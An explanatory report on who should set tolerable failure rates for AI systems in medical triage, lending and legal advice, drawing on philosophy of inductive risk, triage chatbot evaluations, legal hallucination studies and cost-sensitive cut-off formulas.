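# Who Should Set Tolerable Failure Rates for AI in Triage, Credit and Legal Advice

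## What a tolerable failure rate is

AI systems that sort patients by urgency, decide on loans or answer legal questions all get some cases wrong. A system's failure rate is the share of cases of a given type in which it makes a given kind of error. A tolerable failure rate, or limit, is the highest rate that someone responsible for the system will accept.

Telephone triage shows why the limit is hard to choose. A triage tool scores callers on the symptoms they report and sends everyone above a cutoff to hospital. With the same tool and questions, a health service can miss fewer emergencies only by lowering the cutoff, which also sends more people with nothing seriously wrong to hospital.

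Some invented numbers help. Suppose 1,000 people call and 50 of them have a real emergency. The tool's results might look like this:

| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to hospital | 45 (correct) | 190 (false alarms) |
| Told to wait | 5 (missed cases) | 760 (correct) |

A missed case, or false negative, is a case that needed action and did not get it. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case that got action it did not need. Here the tool misses 5 of 50 emergencies, a rate of 10%, and raises a false alarm for 190 of the 950 other callers, a rate of 20%. If the health service lowers the score so that the tool misses only 2 emergencies but sends in 380 people who did not need to go, the missed-case rate falls to 4% and the false-alarm rate doubles to 40%. The tool then catches three more emergencies and causes 190 more needless trips, and the figures in the table are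 not enough to decide whether that is an improvement.

The two rates have to stay separate because a single accuracy figure can hide serious failures. A tool that told all 1,000 callers to wait would be right 95% of the time but miss every emergency. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) makes the same point about cancer. A model that clears every patient is useless, yet it scores very well when few patients have the disease.

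### Failure rate, risk, limit and cut-off

A failure rate measures how often a system makes errors, while risk also depends on how serious they are. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives the usual technical definition of risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. Two triage tools might each miss 10% of the cases that needed a hospital, but the one that mostly misses strokes carries a much higher risk than the one that mostly misses broken wrists.

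Severity is harder to determine than frequency, and Habli does not treat risk as an objective quantity. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats risk as something that exists in the world, but holds that any description or measurement of it depends on the circumstances in which people make it. The difference is small for anyone setting a limit, because on both views the number they are given already includes some judgement. Habli adds that whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, which depends on who bears it and what else is at stake.

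People also confuse the limit with the cut-off. The cut-off is a setting in the tool, the score above which a caller goes to hospital, while the limit is a standard for the results, for example that the tool may tell no more than 5% of callers with emergencies to wait. In the invented example, the original cut-off breaks that limit and the lower one meets it. If the health service also capped false alarms at 25%, neither setting would pass, and quite possibly none in between would either. In that case, moving the cut-off would not help, and the service would need a better tool. *Humble Machines* (2022) illustrates this with two overlapping curves, one for each class of case. Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error and increases the other, but more informative data narrows the curves, so they overlap less and both types of error decrease.

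### Who gets hurt, and by which error

In triage, people fear under-triage, which means ranking a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does (the judgement or outcome that counts as the right answer). The patient bears that harm directly, and it is sometimes fatal. Over-triage, ranking a patient as too urgent, leads to a wasted trip and perhaps some unnecessary tests or treatment. It also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer, including people with real emergencies, so the harm can become serious when there are many false alarms, even though each one does little.

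A credit model predicts whether an applicant will repay. In Karaca's textbook version, the model multiplies facts such as income, savings and financial history by weights, adds them up, and approves the loan if the total clears the cut-off. A missed case is a borrower who gets the loan and defaults, which costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot afford. A false alarm is a wrongful refusal, where the model turns down someone who would have repaid. (Karaca treats approval as the positive result and so calls a wrongful refusal a false negative, but it is a false positive if default is what the model predicts.) The costs in Karaca's example are the bank's own, and the bank sets them by trading its appetite for financial risk against its wish for security. The refused applicant's loss, such as a flat they could not buy or a business they could not start, counts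 only to the extent that the bank also loses a customer.

Legal advice fits the table less neatly, because a system built on a language model writes an answer instead of sorting a case into one of two categories. Some of its errors are still missed cases or false alarms. A tenant with a good defence against eviction may read that they have none, which is a missed case, or a worker may spend months and fees on a claim that does not exist, which is a false alarm. The system can also give an unsupported answer, which misstates the law or cites a source that does not back it. The person who asked usually bears the harm and often has difficulty noticing the mistake, since people ask legal questions when they do not know the law. There may be no score on which to set a cut-off. The nearest equivalent is the point at which the system declines to answer and refers the person to a lawyer.

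### Why data alone cannot fix the limit

A long-running argument in the philosophy of science gives reason to think that testing alone cannot reveal the right limit. The classic statement is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence completely verifies one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compares a test for a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient in a drug with a test for defects in a batch of belt buckles. Anyone sensible would demand far more certainty about the drug, because the consequences of error are morally more serious.

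Rudner found the same judgement in ordinary statistics. A researcher who works at the 5% significance level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of being wrong, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. The argument applies to triage with little adjustment. "This caller does not have an emergency" is a hypothesis, and a tool's advice to wait amounts to accepting it on incomplete evidence.

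The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this chance of error inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that it arises well before the final verdict, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her best example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists examined slides of the same female rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven experts could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

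Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Classifying them as harmless could understate the danger to the public, while classifying them as cancerous could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because they could have recognized slides from the two higher-dose groups by the signs of liver damage. Douglas also observes that, with a given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and that a better test costs money. A two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

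This matters for AI because the right-hand and left-hand columns of the triage table also come from somebody's judgement. If clinicians disagree about which callers really had an emergency, the failure rate reflects a choice about borderline cases even before anyone sets a limit on it.

The best-known reply to Rudner came from the philosopher and logician Richard Jeffrey. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician may want to give it to a child and a vet may want to give it to a monkey, and the same evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. No single verdict on the batch would suit both of them, but if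 the scientist reports the probability that it is free of live virus, each can decide whether that is high enough given how harmful a mistake would be.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the value judgement is still made, only one step earlier. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the strongest against his own view. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele later grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends a repaired version for scientists who advise governments.

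### Why the reply does not help a system that acts

However that dispute is settled, Jeffrey's reply does little to excuse the operator of a triage tool from making value judgments, because the tool has to send each caller to hospital or tell them to wait. Jeffrey himself explains how this differs from holding a belief. Someone who is fairly sure the ice on a lake is thick enough can adjust the size of a bet to match that confidence, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". The tool is in the same position as the skater and as Jeffrey's physician, who does need values on Jeffrey's own account. Any cut-off implies a view of how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip (a short formula makes the link exact), whether or not anybody thought about it that way.

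Often nobody at an institution chose its tolerable failure rate, or whoever did has since left. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers people who rely on opaque algorithms or follow conventions without reflection, and suggests that the values at work may be those of institutions or of people in the past. A clinic that installs a triage tool and keeps the supplier's default cut-off has adopted the supplier's judgement about the clinic's patients.

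The tool could instead show a probability to a nurse, who decides. This is close to what Jeffrey recommended, and it moves the decision to a person. But a limit is still needed, since a nurse with hundreds of callers will work to some rule. Values may also still enter the tool. Karaca argues that they do so during training, when developers set how heavily the learning algorithm penalises each kind of error. Penalising errors equally is also a choice, and a strange one for cancer. But Karaca's worked example is a model that outputs only "accept" or "reject", so the argument has less force against a model trained to estimate probabilities, with the cut-off left to others. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, similarly finds some of the arguments that learning algorithms must be value-laden too hasty, though he thinks that using the algorithms in practice brings in value judgements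 anyway.

There may also be no single trustworthy probability to report. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) points out that when researchers make only assumptions they can defend, the data often yield a range rather than a single figure. An honest report might say that a caller's chance of an emergency is between 3% and 12%. If the cut-off is 10%, the nurse still has to decide which end of the range to act on.

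Karaca argues that comparing a model's predictions with the known answers in a set of test cases is purely factual, and that values decide whether the resulting performance is good enough for the intended use. That seems broadly right, though Douglas's slides show that the "known answers" may themselves contain a judgement. Measurement can establish that a tool misses 4% of emergencies, but somebody has to decide whether 4% is acceptable. Rudner advised making such decisions openly, because people who refuse to look at them still make them, but haphazardly.

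### Four ways of setting the limit

There are four main ways to set a tolerable failure rate. A human-performance standard lets the system fail about as often as people doing the same task. ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the organisation legally responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the burden of any further reduction would grossly outweigh the benefit. In deliberation, people affected by the errors hear evidence, discuss the trade-offs and reach a judgement together. With a regulator-fixed limit, a public authority sets a numerical failure rate before anyone deploys the system.

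These methods can conflict, and choosing between them is partly a question of who has authority. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which they say spread critical value choices, including the setting of acceptable risk levels, across different actors. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve what counts as safe, and that developers need channels for affected people to object.

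All four methods face two practical problems. The first is that errors can fall unevenly. Suppose a triage tool misses 4% of emergencies overall, which is within a 5% limit. If four fifths of the emergencies come from one group of patients and the tool misses 2% of those, it misses 12% of the rest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge to predict people's life outcomes, and concludes that designers of algorithmic policies should expect the models to do consistently badly for large subgroups.

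The other problem is drift, a gradual change in the failure rate after deployment. It can happen when a new illness changes who calls, a hospital changes its admission practice, or the supplier updates the software. A tool that missed 4% of emergencies when the health service approved it may be missing 7% two years later, even though the cut-off and the official limit are the same and nothing has visibly broken.

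## Counting failures in triage, credit and legal advice

A 5% limit means little until someone defines what counts as a failure, which cases go into the total, and what standard is used to judge a result wrong. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of chatbots on written respiratory cases, the same results can pass or fail depending on these choices. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 ranked the patient as less urgent than the reference standard in 7 of 150 responses, or 4.7%, which would pass a 5% limit. Among the 50 responses about high-risk patients, it did so in 4, or 8%, which would fail. It gave no explicit recommendation in 2 more of the 150 responses. Counting those as failures raises the total to 9 of 150, or 6%, which would also fail.

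### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature that gives people guidance about their health, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February, as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. This gave them 60 written cases across 21 areas of medicine. They ran each case under 16 conditions, which combined the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender, whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses.

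The prompt told the tool to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians supplied the reference standard. Working separately from published guidelines, they assigned each vignette a level of urgency, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All three were also authors of the study. For half the vignettes they settled on a single right answer, and for the other half they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The headline rates come from the first half only, which Ramaswamy and colleagues break down as follows:

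| Right answer | Vignettes | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home. The over-triage was less serious than the 65% figure suggests. According to the trade news outlet Healthcare Brew (2026), the tool sent none of those non-urgent patients to an emergency room, but told them to do things like book an appointment. Over-triage was more serious in the third row, where the only level above the right answer is the emergency department.

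A remark playing down the symptoms had a significant effect only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. Only 21 of those 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the remark seems mainly to have made the advice less stable rather than laxer. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. The tool under-triaged Black patients slightly more often (17.0% of urgent cases against 14.3%), and the authors told the journal's referees that with so few errors they could not exclude a clinically meaningful difference.

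They also counted a failure that the letters do not capture. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to show users at high risk of suicide an alert that points them to a crisis line. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a suicide method, the alert appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results and in none of the 16 when test results were included. The alert needs its own failure rate because a tool can choose the right letter and still omit it.

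### Two illnesses behind one percentage

The headline figure of 52% represents 33 of 64 responses, split evenly between two scenarios. The tool under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32 (16%).

After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the authors added four textbook ones (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool got all 128 responses right. Across all six scenarios, it failed in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is the tool's failure rate for emergencies in general, because the authors didn't choose the scenarios to match the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

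The emergency failure rate depends just as much on the physicians' labels. They labelled twelve more scenarios, including appendicitis and a bleed in the upper gut, "C or D", so the tool was right whether it said to see a doctor within two days or to go to hospital now. Its answers fell within that range 99.5% of the time. Stricter physicians might have classed some of those cases as emergencies, and the emergency failure rate would then have been based on a much larger and different set of answers.

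### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They work in Australia, where ChatGPT Health was not available, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the four emergency vignettes under-triaged the patient. When they reworded the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models reply in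 prose, the rate was 50%. When the models got the same reworded messages but had to answer with one letter, it was 21%.

All the prose failures were graded C, meaning "within 24–48 hours". The typical reply to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to take them. Two language models graded this reply C because their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. A patient who followed the advice closely would probably have reached hospital in time.

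The 17% does not show that newer models have fixed the problem. The retest used only the plainest of the 16 conditions, under which ChatGPT Health failed on 1 of the 4 emergency vignettes. With the original prompt, the newer models failed only on the asthma case without test results, where ChatGPT Health also usually answered C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that they collected new replies for each format, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it.

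They also asked a physician to review a sample of the prose replies. On the 15 most contested ones, the physician's own choice of urgency fell inside the original study's accepted range only 6 times, though this was one doctor judging deliberately hard cases. The physician also did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues have a good reason to disagree about the version with test results, since guidelines treat that patient's raised carbon dioxide and poor airflow as signs of approaching respiratory failure. But the disagreement suggests that a kappa of 0.90 among three colleagues using the same guidelines overstates how much doctors in general would agree.

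### Other cases, other standards

The mix of test cases can inflate a tool's accuracy or leave its worst errors almost untested. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89%, but half its vignettes described patients who needed the emergency department, so a program that sent everyone there would have scored 50%. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* covers 9,900 assessments by 22 models, but only two of its 45 cases were emergencies.

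The standard may also be another algorithm. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. The best model got 72.1% of synthetic cases right. On 10,000 real cases, the models were compared with an existing triage algorithm, and the highest agreement was 56.1%. Either algorithm may be wrong when the two disagree, so turning the 56.1% into a failure rate would require a third opinion on the disputed cases.

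Failures can also be counted by patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan facilities, in which experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. They judged that it had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Outcomes are closer to what patients care about than answers to vignettes, but they reflect the clinician and the AI together, and most people recover whatever anyone advises. If a tool tells someone with a real emergency to wait and they happen to survive, an outcome measure may record no failure.

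An operator also cannot find the failures by asking the model to rate its confidence. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time.

### What a written case leaves out

Whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter and put them in order. Ramaswamy and colleagues think their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real patients leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest the rates could instead be too high, because a real chatbot can ask for what is missing. In their retest, 60% of the prose replies made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question, which no one answered.

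An experiment with members of the public supports the more pessimistic view. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave volunteers a medical scenario to act out and randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever sources they would normally use at home. According to the statistics blog StatsChat, the researchers picked chatbots that recognised the condition in nearly every case when given the scenario directly. The volunteers who used them still did no better than those who did not. In conversation, the chatbots could ask for missing details, but people could also describe the problem badly or misread the reply. Later models may handle this better, but we cannot tell from a vignette whether they do, whether patients follow the advice, or how common each kind of case is among the people who ask.

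### When a legal answer counts as wrong

A triage tool picks one of a few urgency levels, while a legal answer may run to several hundred words and make a dozen claims. Legal publishers began to advertise research tools free of "hallucinations" without agreeing on what the word meant. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) note in *Hallucination-Free* that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes. LexisNexis promised linked citations free of hallucinations, which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard while citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in every answer, whether or not it was relevant.

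Magesh and colleagues first check whether an answer is correct, and any false statement makes it incorrect. If the answer is correct, they check its sources. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded because the case does not support the claim. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded. The researchers count incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, which amount to what this report calls unsupported answers. They count ungrounded answers and refusals as incomplete because these assert nothing false.

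"Hallucination-Free?" reports how three commercial legal research tools answered just over 200 questions in spring 2024. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% for Lexis+ AI to 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. These figures describe old products, but they show how a single rate can mislead. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, against 18% for Lexis+ AI. Nearly half of Practical Law's complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis's. A regulator that capped hallucinations but ignored incomplete answers would reward a tool for rarely answering.

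Longer answers also fail more often when failures are counted per answer, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. If each claim had a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims would contain at least one error 18% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims 33% of the time. Counted per claim, both would have the same 2% error rate. Counting per claim may be fairer for a lawyer who checks each citation, but a tenant who acts on the whole answer probably cares whether anything in it is wrong.

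The Stanford scheme marks an answer as correct if everything in it is true, even if it does not fully address the question. This is another way the scheme suits lawyers, who can do further research. But if a tenant facing eviction gets a true answer that omits their one good defence, a test of legal advice for the public would have to count that answer as a missed case.

Later results are hard to compare with these. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* summarises a July 2025 test by the company Vals AI, in which legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT, with web search, was 80% accurate. The closest Stanford figure is Lexis+ AI's 65% accuracy rate, not its 17% hallucination rate, and even the accuracy figures are only roughly comparable because the questions and products differed. LLRX also describes a trial with 127 law students, in which those who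 used a legal tool that retrieves documents handed in work with about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. The trial counted the errors left after the students had worked with the output, so it gives little evidence about people with no legal training.

LLRX cites a study that tested chatbots used by the public on the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The models dated from 2024 and have since been replaced, so these rates are out of date, but a tool with a good record on Californian law may still have no measured record on the law of New South Wales. LLRX also reports nearly 1,000 documented court filings with AI-invented material. This count can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, or how many inventions went unnoticed.

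### The loans that nobody made

A false legal citation can be found in the text, but when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment record to prove the refusal wrong. The lender's accounts show only the opposite error, when it approves someone who defaults and records a loss.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and a lender approves 7,000, of whom 350 default. The lender can measure its 5% default rate exactly, but it can't tell from its own records how many of the 3,000 applicants it refused would have defaulted. If 60% of them would have, it wrongly turned away 1,200 people, or 15% of all the applicants who would have repaid. If only 20% would have, it wrongly turned away 2,400, or 27%.

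Lenders call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference". The simplest method is to fit a model to the approved borrowers and apply it to the refused applicants. This works if refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded income, debts and history, but often they do not. For example, a loan officer may have approved a few people with weak scores because of job offers that were never recorded. The model will then be too optimistic about everyone else with a weak score. Giving extra weight to the approved borrowers who most resemble the refused ones relies on the same assumption. Further below the cut-off, there may be no approved borrowers to fit the model to, so its predictions there are little better than guesses.

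Some lenders correct for this by assuming that refused applicants would default at, say, one and a half times the predicted rate. The multiplier largely determines the estimate, and lenders usually set it by judgement.

If an applicant refused by one bank borrowed elsewhere, credit bureau records sometimes show the bank whether they repaid. This evidence covers only people whom another lender accepted, who are probably better risks than those whom every lender refused. The other loan may also have been smaller or carried a much higher interest rate. Whether the applicant would have repaid the first bank depends partly on the terms it would have offered, since a borrower who could manage payments at 8% interest may default at 30%.

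A lender can also learn from variation in its own decisions. When it lowers its cut-off, it can see how well the newly accepted borrowers repay. If it assigns applications to loan officers at random, it can compare the borrowers approved by strict and lenient officers. Both methods provide some information about applicants near the cut-off but almost none about those far below it.

The most direct method is to approve a random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and see how many default. If 120 of 300 such borrowers default, the lender can estimate that group's default rate at 40%, give or take about 5 or 6 percentage points, without assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones. The lender has also made 120 bad loans and left those borrowers with debts they could not repay, so lenders keep such samples small and seldom include applicants far below the cut-off. These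 samples are probably still the best evidence available, and a regulator that wanted to set a limit on wrongful refusals would have to decide whether to require them. Without such a sample, a lender should report a range and state the assumption behind each end.

Even the count of visible errors depends on how a lender defines default. A lender might define it as falling 90 days behind within the first 12 months, or within the first 24. The longer window will include more failures among the same loans, but it delays the result by a year.

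### How many clean cases a test needs

A tool that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 test cases without a failure about once in 20 attempts, so a clean run of 300 doesn't show that a tool's failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 300 cases without a failure show that the rate is below about 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

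Each failure in a test increases the number of cases needed to show that the failure rate is below 1%, to about 475 with one failure and about 630 with two.

The cases also have to belong to the class that the limit covers. A limit on missed emergencies has to be tested on emergencies, and in the previous section's invented telephone service, 50 callers in every 1,000 had one. Collecting 3,000 emergencies would therefore take about 60,000 calls, each with a reliable diagnosis.

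Independence between tests is the assumption that fails most easily. By the rule of three, ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers on textbook emergencies would put its failure rate on such cases below 2.3%. But the 128 cases were variations on four scenarios, and one of the referees objected that such variations hardly count as separate tests if they barely affect the answer. In the extreme case where each scenario counts once, four correct results show only that the rate is below about 53%. The right upper bound is somewhere between these two figures, and only testing more scenarios would narrow the range.

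Disagreement between graders limits how precisely a test can measure the failure rate of legal answers. When Magesh and colleagues had another person regrade 48 answers, the new grades matched the originals 85.4% of the time and differed on 7 answers. A test of 3,000 answers can show that the failure rate is below 0.1% only if none fails, so a single doubtful grade could decide whether the tool passed.

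## Weighing one kind of error against the other

A limit on missed cases also determines how many false alarms a service will accept, because with a given tool, reducing one rate raises the other. In the invented telephone service, a 5% limit on missed emergencies rules out the original cut-off. If the lower cut-off is the only alternative, the service must accept 190 extra needless trips to catch three more emergencies, or about 63 trips for each.

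At the lower cut-off, the tool raises about 8 false alarms for every emergency it catches (380 for 48). This average understates how many false alarms the change adds for each extra emergency caught, because most of those 48 callers would have gone to hospital anyway. The trade-off between the two errors depends on the callers whom the change affects.

### From an exchange rate to a cut-off

A service can also start from the exchange rate between the two errors and work out the cut-off. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the least expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that a caller has an emergency, and let C(false alarm) and C(missed case) be the harm each error does compared with getting that case right.

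1. Sending the caller to hospital is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm).
2. Telling the caller to wait is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C(missed case).
3. The service should send the caller when waiting costs more, that is, when *p* × C(missed case) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm).
4. Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives *p* × [C(false alarm) + C(missed case)] > C(false alarm), and dividing gives the cut-off:

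*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed case)]

The cut-off depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so the harm can be measured in any unit, and Elkan notes that it need not be money. If one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless referrals, the cut-off is 1/51, and the service should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 2%. In the invented service, 3 of the 193 callers between the two cut-offs have an emergency, or 1.6%. They should stay at home if the ratio is 50 to 1, but all go in if it is 100 to 1, because the cut-off then drops to about 1%.

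If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Elkan points out that standard learning methods use this cut-off by default because they are designed to maximize accuracy. A triage tool that kept the default would tell a caller with a 40% chance of an emergency to wait.

The formula also requires scores that are real probabilities, so about 2 in 100 callers scored at 2% must actually have an emergency. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that scores that only rank cases are not enough. The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which is doubtful once needless visits start to lengthen the queue.

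In 2015 NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, lowered the risk of cancer at which a GP should make an urgent referral from 5% to 3%. By the formula, a missed cancer counted as 19 times as bad as a needless referral under the old threshold and counts as about 32 times as bad under the new one. According to Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, clinicians reached 3% by consensus, weighing earlier diagnosis against needless anxiety and an overburdened service. The researchers would prefer different thresholds for different cancers, lower where the next step is a chest X-ray and higher where it is an endoscopy.

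Average risk can mislead when working out how a referral rule weighs the two errors. Women whose blood test for ovarian cancer comes back at or above the usual cut-off have a 9% risk on average, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of about 1%. Referring her implies that missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while the average suggests about 10 times.

Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds*, used the records of 150,921 English adults aged 40 or over to estimate the effect of lowering the cut-off further. A cut-off of 2% (49 to 1) would make 8% more people eligible for urgent investigation than 3% (32 to 1) does, and a cut-off of 1% (99 to 1) would make 136% more eligible. Nearly all of the increase would therefore come from the step between 2% and 1%.

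### Whose losses the lender counts

Suppose a lender earns 300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 6,000 on a default. The lender loses 300 by wrongly refusing someone, so it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 300/6,300, or 4.8%. If each wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 600, perhaps because they borrow elsewhere on worse terms, counting that loss raises the cut-off to 900/6,900, or 13%. An applicant with a 10% chance of default now gets the loan, although the model's prediction hasn't changed.

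Counting more people's losses can also tighten lending, because a default can hurt the borrower too, through debt collection and a damaged credit record. If that harm comes to 3,000, the cut-off falls back to 9.1% and the lender refuses the same applicant after all.

| Losses counted | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Cost of a default | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's only | 300 | 6,000 | 4.8% |
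| Lender's and refused applicant's | 900 | 6,000 | 13.0% |
| Lender's, refused applicant's and defaulting borrower's | 900 | 9,000 | 9.1% |

In credit, weighing the errors usually starts with the lender's losses. A tutorial for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, uses a set of German credit records in which approving a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good one. It chooses the cut-off that minimises the "business cost". At that ratio, this means refusing anyone whose estimated chance of default is above about 17%.

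Elkan had criticised the cost table that comes with those records. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. This error leaves the cut-off at 17% but makes the totals wrong. In Elkan's example, one bank has four customers (a good one approved, a good one refused, a bad one approved and a bad one refused), and another has four who all repay. The first bank ends up 8 units worse off, but the gap is only 6 using the table's costs. That could matter to anyone comparing a lender's total losses between two years with different applicants.

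### When the system declines to answer

A legal advice system can also abstain, either by saying that it does not know or by sending the person to a lawyer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such a system with two numbers, the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases. Medicine has long had a similar option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the higher one, and orders a test in between.

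A system can abstain instead of answering, and how much harm that does depends on who decides next. Let W be the harm of a wrong answer and N the harm of no answer, both compared with a correct answer. If the system is right with probability *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × W if it answers and N if it abstains, so it should answer only when *p* is above 1 − N/W.

A lawyer who gets no answer has to look the point up. If a wrong citation is 50 times as bad as that, the system should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. A tenant who has no lawyer and a hearing on Monday may get no other help. If silence is half as bad for them as a wrong answer, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A free advice line that can take the call would make silence less harmful and so raise the required confidence. The tenant's difficulty in spotting a mistake would also raise it, because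 it makes a wrong answer more harmful. The same limit on wrong answers could easily be too loose for the lawyer and too strict for the tenant.

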